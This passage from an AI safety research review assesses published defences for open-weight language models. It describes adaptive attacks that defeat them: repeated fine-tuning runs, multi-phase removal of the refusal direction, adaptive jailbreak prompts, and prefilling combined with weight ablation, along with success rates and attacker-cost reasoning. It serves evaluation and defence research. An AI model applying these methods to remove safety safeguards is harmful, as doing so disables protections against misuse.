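The mixed results for safety pretraining may reflect a problem that affects the evidence for all three views. An attack success rate measures one defence against one attack. If the attacker chose a method before seeing the defence, a low rate may mean that the defence is strong, or only that this attack misses its weaknesses. For example, DDO's decoys mislead an attacker who measures the refusal direction once, but the theorem behind them does not cover an attacker who measures it again. In an adaptive attack, the attacker redesigns the method for the particular defence.

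Comparisons between robustness to prompts and robustness to weight edits are especially sensitive to how well the attacks are adapted to the defence. Suppose a defence is weak against both, but the evaluator uses an adaptive attack for only one. The defence fails that test and passes the other, which looks like evidence that the two kinds of robustness are separate. If the evaluator uses poorly matched attacks for both, the defence passes both tests, and robustness seems to transfer. The view that tampering tests also cover prompts depends on comparing the best tampering attack with the best prompt attack, so a weak attack of either kind can change the result.

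### Repeating the fine-tuning attacks on RepNoise and TAR

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) began this criticism for open-weight safeguards in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They repeated, with small changes, the tests that the developers of RepNoise and TAR had run on their own defences. They used the released models, which have 7 and 8 billion parameters, and attacked them only by fine-tuning, which is all that either defence is claimed to resist.

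The original code for testing RepNoise presented the training examples in the same order every time, so the attack always gave the same result. Qi and colleagues first changed this by shuffling the examples and running each attack five times. At two of the three training speeds they tried, the worst of the five runs made the model almost as harmful as the undefended Llama-2-7B. The developers' published figures were accurate, since they lay within the range of the five runs, but a single run was a poor guide to the worst case.

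TAR gave a similar result. Its developers reported that two fine-tuning attacks failed completely and that a third raised the model's score on the hazardous biology exam to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, the best run of each attack exceeded 60%, close to the original model's score.

A short calculation shows why repetition matters so much. If one run of an attack succeeds with probability $q$, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent runs succeeds is

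$$1-(1-q)^n .$$

With $q=0.3$, a single run usually fails, but at least one of five runs succeeds 83% of the time. The attacker needs $1/q$ runs on average, or between three and four. A defence that makes 70% of attacks fail at random therefore only roughly triples the attacker's work.

Qi and colleagues also replaced the developers' training code with a widely used implementation of the same procedure, and the attacks on both defences became more reliable. With a slightly different training schedule, an attack on TAR that had sometimes failed succeeded consistently. In the attacks that TAR had withstood, the first weight updates were extremely large and the model's error jumped, which probably damaged the model. Starting with smaller updates avoided the jump. Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR's protection depends on this early instability. If so, TAR can pass a tampering test because of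 an instability that gives no protection against prompts.

Qi and colleagues also raised an early TAR release's score on the biology exam without altering its weights or writing a jailbreak. The model scored about 25%, the same as guessing, when it received the questions in the developers' format. It scored above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the same questions into its normal chat template, let it answer freely and extracted its choices from the replies. A later release did not have this weakness but reacted too strongly to harmless biology questions.

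Averaging results across attacks can also hide a failure. In the version of the TAR study that Qi and colleagues examined, the main result was an average over 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations on fine-tuning with the same dataset. Only two used LoRA, and both largely broke the defence. If 26 attacks left the exam score at 25% and two raised it to 65%, the average would be about 28%, and the defence would look nearly intact. Qi and colleagues also report a claim that TAR resists up to 5,000 training steps, while Tamirisa and colleagues claim hundreds in their published abstract.

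### Removing the refusal direction eight times

Muhamed and colleagues also used an adaptive attack to test defences against refusal ablation. Their attacker has the defended model's weights and removes the refusal direction from its activations. The attacker then measures again how activations differ between harmful and harmless prompts, and removes any new direction that appears. The attack runs for up to eight phases, each keeping all the earlier removals in place.

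The test used versions of Llama-3-8B. RepBend is a defence that retrains the model to reshape its activations. RR, the rerouting defence, is also called circuit breakers. The last column of the table shows the results of an automated search that tries many weight edits and keeps the one that removes the most refusals. The search made 200 attempts on each model. Success rates are percentages.

| Defence | One removal | Worst of eight phases | Writing quality after eight phases (MT-Bench, out of 10) | Automated edit search |
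|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepBend | 4.8 | 58 | 6.17 | 1.3 |
| ReFAT | 4.4 | 60 | 4.01 | 85.3 |
| DDO | 1.8 | 65 | 5.82 | 18.0 |
| Circuit breakers | 1.1 | 75 | 5.90 | 24.0 |

All four defences look strong after one removal, but each fails on more than half of the requests in its worst phase. Their ranking also reverses exactly, with circuit breakers best against one removal and worst against eight. The reversal is weaker evidence than it looks because DDO's eight-phase result comes from a version with eight groups of decoy neurons, while its other success rates come from a simpler version. Muhamed and colleagues also scored the eight-phase test with one judge and the other attacks with the average of three. The gap between 58% and 65% could also be chance on a test set of ordinary size. These problems probably don't explain most of the rise in failures from below 5% to above 50%.

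The ReFAT model scored 7.37 on MT-Bench before any attack and 2.46 after the first phase of removal. Some of its apparent resistance to ablation may therefore come from losing the ability to write a coherent answer, rather than from having learned another way to refuse. This matters for the view that both kinds of attack act on one refusal mechanism, because ReFAT was an early test of that view's prediction.

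The automated search and the eight-phase attack lead to different conclusions about which defence is best. An evaluator who ran only the search would conclude that RepBend is almost immune and that ReFAT gives no protection compared with the undefended model, on which the search succeeded 88.7% of the time, whereas one who ran only the eight-phase attack would rate the two defences about equally. The search edits stored weights and the eight-phase attack changes activations, and neither sets an upper limit on what the other can achieve.

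### Prompts designed against the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the main study of adaptive prompts, by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions. They attacked 12 published defences, choosing for each the method they thought most likely to work. They drew on four kinds of attack. The first uses the model's gradients to find damaging tokens. The second trains a language model to write prompts by rewarding it when they succeed. The third is a search program that keeps the most promising prompts and rewrites them. The fourth uses prompts written by people in an online competition with more than 500 participants.

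The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Against one defence, the success rate rose from 2% with a standard set of attack prompts to 96% with the search program. A filter that screens the model's input did better than most, but the search still got past it 71% of the time.

On a selected subset of defences and tasks, the search program succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them. An evaluator can therefore underestimate the attack success rate even when using an adaptive program.

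Ten of the 12 defences mainly address prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in text that the model reads for its user, such as an email. The remaining two mainly address jailbreaks. One adds an optimised instruction to every conversation, and attacks on it succeeded 96 to 98% of the time. The other, circuit breakers, failed on 100% of the harmful requests. Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures cannot be used to rank the defences, because they evaluated each one on the test from its original paper.

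Circuit breakers is the only defence tested in both this study and the eight-phase test, and its results show that which view seems right can depend on the choice of attack. Muhamed and colleagues found that GCG's optimised suffixes, used without adaptation, succeeded against it only 3.8% of the time.

| | One removal of the refusal direction: 1.1% | Eight phases of removal: 75% |
|---|---|---|
| **GCG suffixes: 3.8%** | Robust at both levels | Robust to prompts only |
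| **Adaptive prompts: 100%** | Robust to weight and activation changes only | Weak at both levels |

The top left result would support transfer of robustness, and the two mixed results would support separation. Only the bottom right result comes from adaptive attacks at both levels. The numbers come from different experiments with different judges, and possibly different versions of the model, but the gaps are very large.

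To settle the disagreement over whether robustness transfers, researchers need a defence that withstands adaptive attacks on at least one level, and none of the defences in these two studies clearly does. Neither study includes Fail-Closed Alignment, which had low attack success rates at both levels in its developers' tests. It would be a good candidate for independent researchers to try to break.

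### Attacks that change the model and the prompt

Kuo and colleagues also combined their two attacks, ablating the refusal direction and then prefilling the reply with an agreeable opening. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model defended with SEAM, prefilling alone succeeded on 20% of requests, ablation alone on 41%, and the two together on 80%.

The combined attack worked on some requests where neither attack worked alone. Separately, the two attacks could have succeeded on at most 20 + 41 = 61% of the requests, and on fewer if both worked on some of the same requests, so at least 19% required the combination. On the 1-billion-parameter version, the attacks succeeded on 14% and 38% of requests separately and 61% together, so the same was true of at least 9%.

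The earlier example of a model that refuses at a harm reading of 1 or higher shows how this can happen. A plain harmful request has a reading of 2.0. A prompt that lowers the reading by 40% brings it to 1.2, and the model still refuses. A weight edit that weakens the signal by 40% has the same effect. If the attacker uses both, the reading falls to 2.0 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.72, and the model complies. Testing each attack separately shows that the model has some margin left but doesn't measure how much.

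The same thing can happen when a model has two separate safeguards. Suppose it normally refuses at the start of a reply, and also stops partway through if the reply becomes harmful. A prefilled opening bypasses only the first safeguard, and an edit that disables the second leaves the first in place, so the attacker needs both methods. A combined attack can therefore succeed whether the model's resistance depends on one shared mechanism or on separate ones. Either way, a developer cannot infer that a model that passes each test separately would also pass a combined test.

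Adding the opening did not always help the attack. On the 8-billion-parameter SEAM model, ablation's success rate stayed at 73% on one set of requests and fell from 96% to 88% on another. Against TAR on the 3-billion-parameter model, it fell from 22% to 13%. A fixed opening does not suit every request, and a real attacker would leave it out when it lowered the success rate, so these lower figures are not evidence that the models are safer against a combined attacker.

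In its main experiments, *TamperBench* tested 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters against nine attacks. For each model and attack, a program tried 40 configurations and kept the most harmful one that lowered the model's score on a knowledge exam by no more than a tenth. The most severe attack was usually jailbreak-tuning, which further trains a model to comply with a particular jailbreak prompt that the attacker then uses on the altered model. Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-Tuning*, found that this combination was generally more effective than fine-tuning or prompting alone, and that stronger jailbreak prompts tended to produce stronger fine-tuning attacks, though they caution that they had few data points.

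Jailbreak-tuning ranked first on 14 of the 21 models, but by a small margin. Its average harm score was 0.84 out of 1, against 0.82 for ordinary harmful fine-tuning of all the weights and 0.81 for the LoRA version. These scores combine willingness to answer with the quality of the answer, so they are not success rates. Ordinary fine-tuning had already removed most of the models' resistance, so a prompt could add little. A combined attack's advantage should be easier to see on a model that withstands fine-tuning, but all 21 models reached at least 0.74 under their worst attack.

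Five of the models were defended versions of Llama-3-8B. Only TAR reduced the worst score noticeably, by 0.12. Even before the attack, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on the knowledge exam, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Preliminary tests on larger models gave no sign that size helps. After harmful fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B scored 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter models in the same families.

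Because prompts often transfer between related models, access to a base model's weights can also help someone attack a hosted model derived from it.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* recommends testing open models at the prompt, activation and weight levels before release. The results for SEAM are a reason to also test combinations of these levels.

### Raising the attacker's cost

Defenders can reply that few safeguards stop every attacker, and that one which makes attacks slower or harder still prevents some harm. Qi and colleagues, despite their criticism, point out that safes are rated for limited resistance. A common rating means that a safe will withstand an expert with a limited set of ordinary tools for 15 minutes. Muhamed and colleagues make a similarly limited claim for DDO, which they say makes the easiest attacks take more effort but is not a guarantee.

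The study of adaptive prompts does not refute this reply, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers large computing budgets and did not measure how much computing each success took. They accept that filters have practical value against unsophisticated attackers. They also argue that a defence is not secure in the way good encryption is if it can be broken in a day on a cluster of ordinary processors. Both points can be true, since needing a day on a cluster would deter many people but would hardly hinder a well-funded group.

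To support the reply, developers would have to measure cost directly. Let $b_{\text{def}}(p)$ be the budget that an attacker needs to reach success rate $p$ on the defended model, and $b_0(p)$ the budget for the same rate on the undefended one. The defence multiplies the attacker's cost by

$$m(p)=\frac{b_{\text{def}}(p)}{b_0(p)} .$$

Most evaluations fix one budget and report one success rate, which gives a single point on each curve and cannot determine $m$.

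Kuo and colleagues come closer, because they report how the success of ablation grows with the number of edits tried. On one set of requests, an attacker who picked edits at random needed 10 of them to succeed on 26% of requests against SEAM, and the full search of 96 to reach the same rate against TAR. By this measure, TAR forces the attacker to try nearly ten times as many edits as SEAM does. But trying 96 edits is still a small automated job, and a fair estimate of $m$ would need the same curve for the undefended model. The results for TAR also need checking, because the paper gives both 33% and 77% as the success rate of the full search on another set of requests, HarmBench.

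*TamperBench* offers some evidence that defences can stop weaker attackers. It limited one fine-tuning attack to a short run on mostly harmless data, then adjusted two defences to resist it. Adjusting one of them, Booster, lowered the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. Against the full-strength attack, the harm score was at least 0.82 for every version of both defences. A company can hold attackers to something like the weaker attack if it offers fine-tuning as a service and checks what its customers upload, but not if it publishes the weights.

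A defence can also raise the level of skill an attack requires. DDO reduced the success rate of the automated edit search from 88.7% to 18%, and according to Muhamed and colleagues, this search requires no expertise in machine learning. Repeated measurement raised the success rate to 65%, but the attacker has to know how to do it. This is probably the best evidence in these studies for the defenders' reply. One run of DDO also takes only about two minutes on a single processor, compared with 1 to 15 hours for the trained defences, so it does not have to deter many attackers to be worth using. The skill barrier could disappear quickly if somebody adds repeated measurement to a public tool.

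Attackers can share their work, which weakens the cost argument for open models. If breaking a defence costs $C$ and $n$ people use the result, the cost per person is $C/n$ plus the effort of downloading it. Muhamed and colleagues cite an audit that found more than 8,600 altered models with weakened safeguards in public collections, with tens of millions of downloads. Attackers can also share what they learn about a defence. On BeaverTails, a single edit chosen at random succeeded against SEAM 4% of the time, compared with 58% for an edit selected by an earlier search, and only one person has to do that search.

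Prompts can spread in the same way, but a company that hosts its model can watch for popular prompts and change the safeguard. Making attacks harder by a given amount is therefore likely to deter more attacks on a hosted model than on an open one. For open models, it would help to know how long after a release somebody publishes a working altered copy, and whether this takes longer for defended models. Researchers would also need to check that the altered copies still work well, since success rates don't show whether an attack damaged the model.
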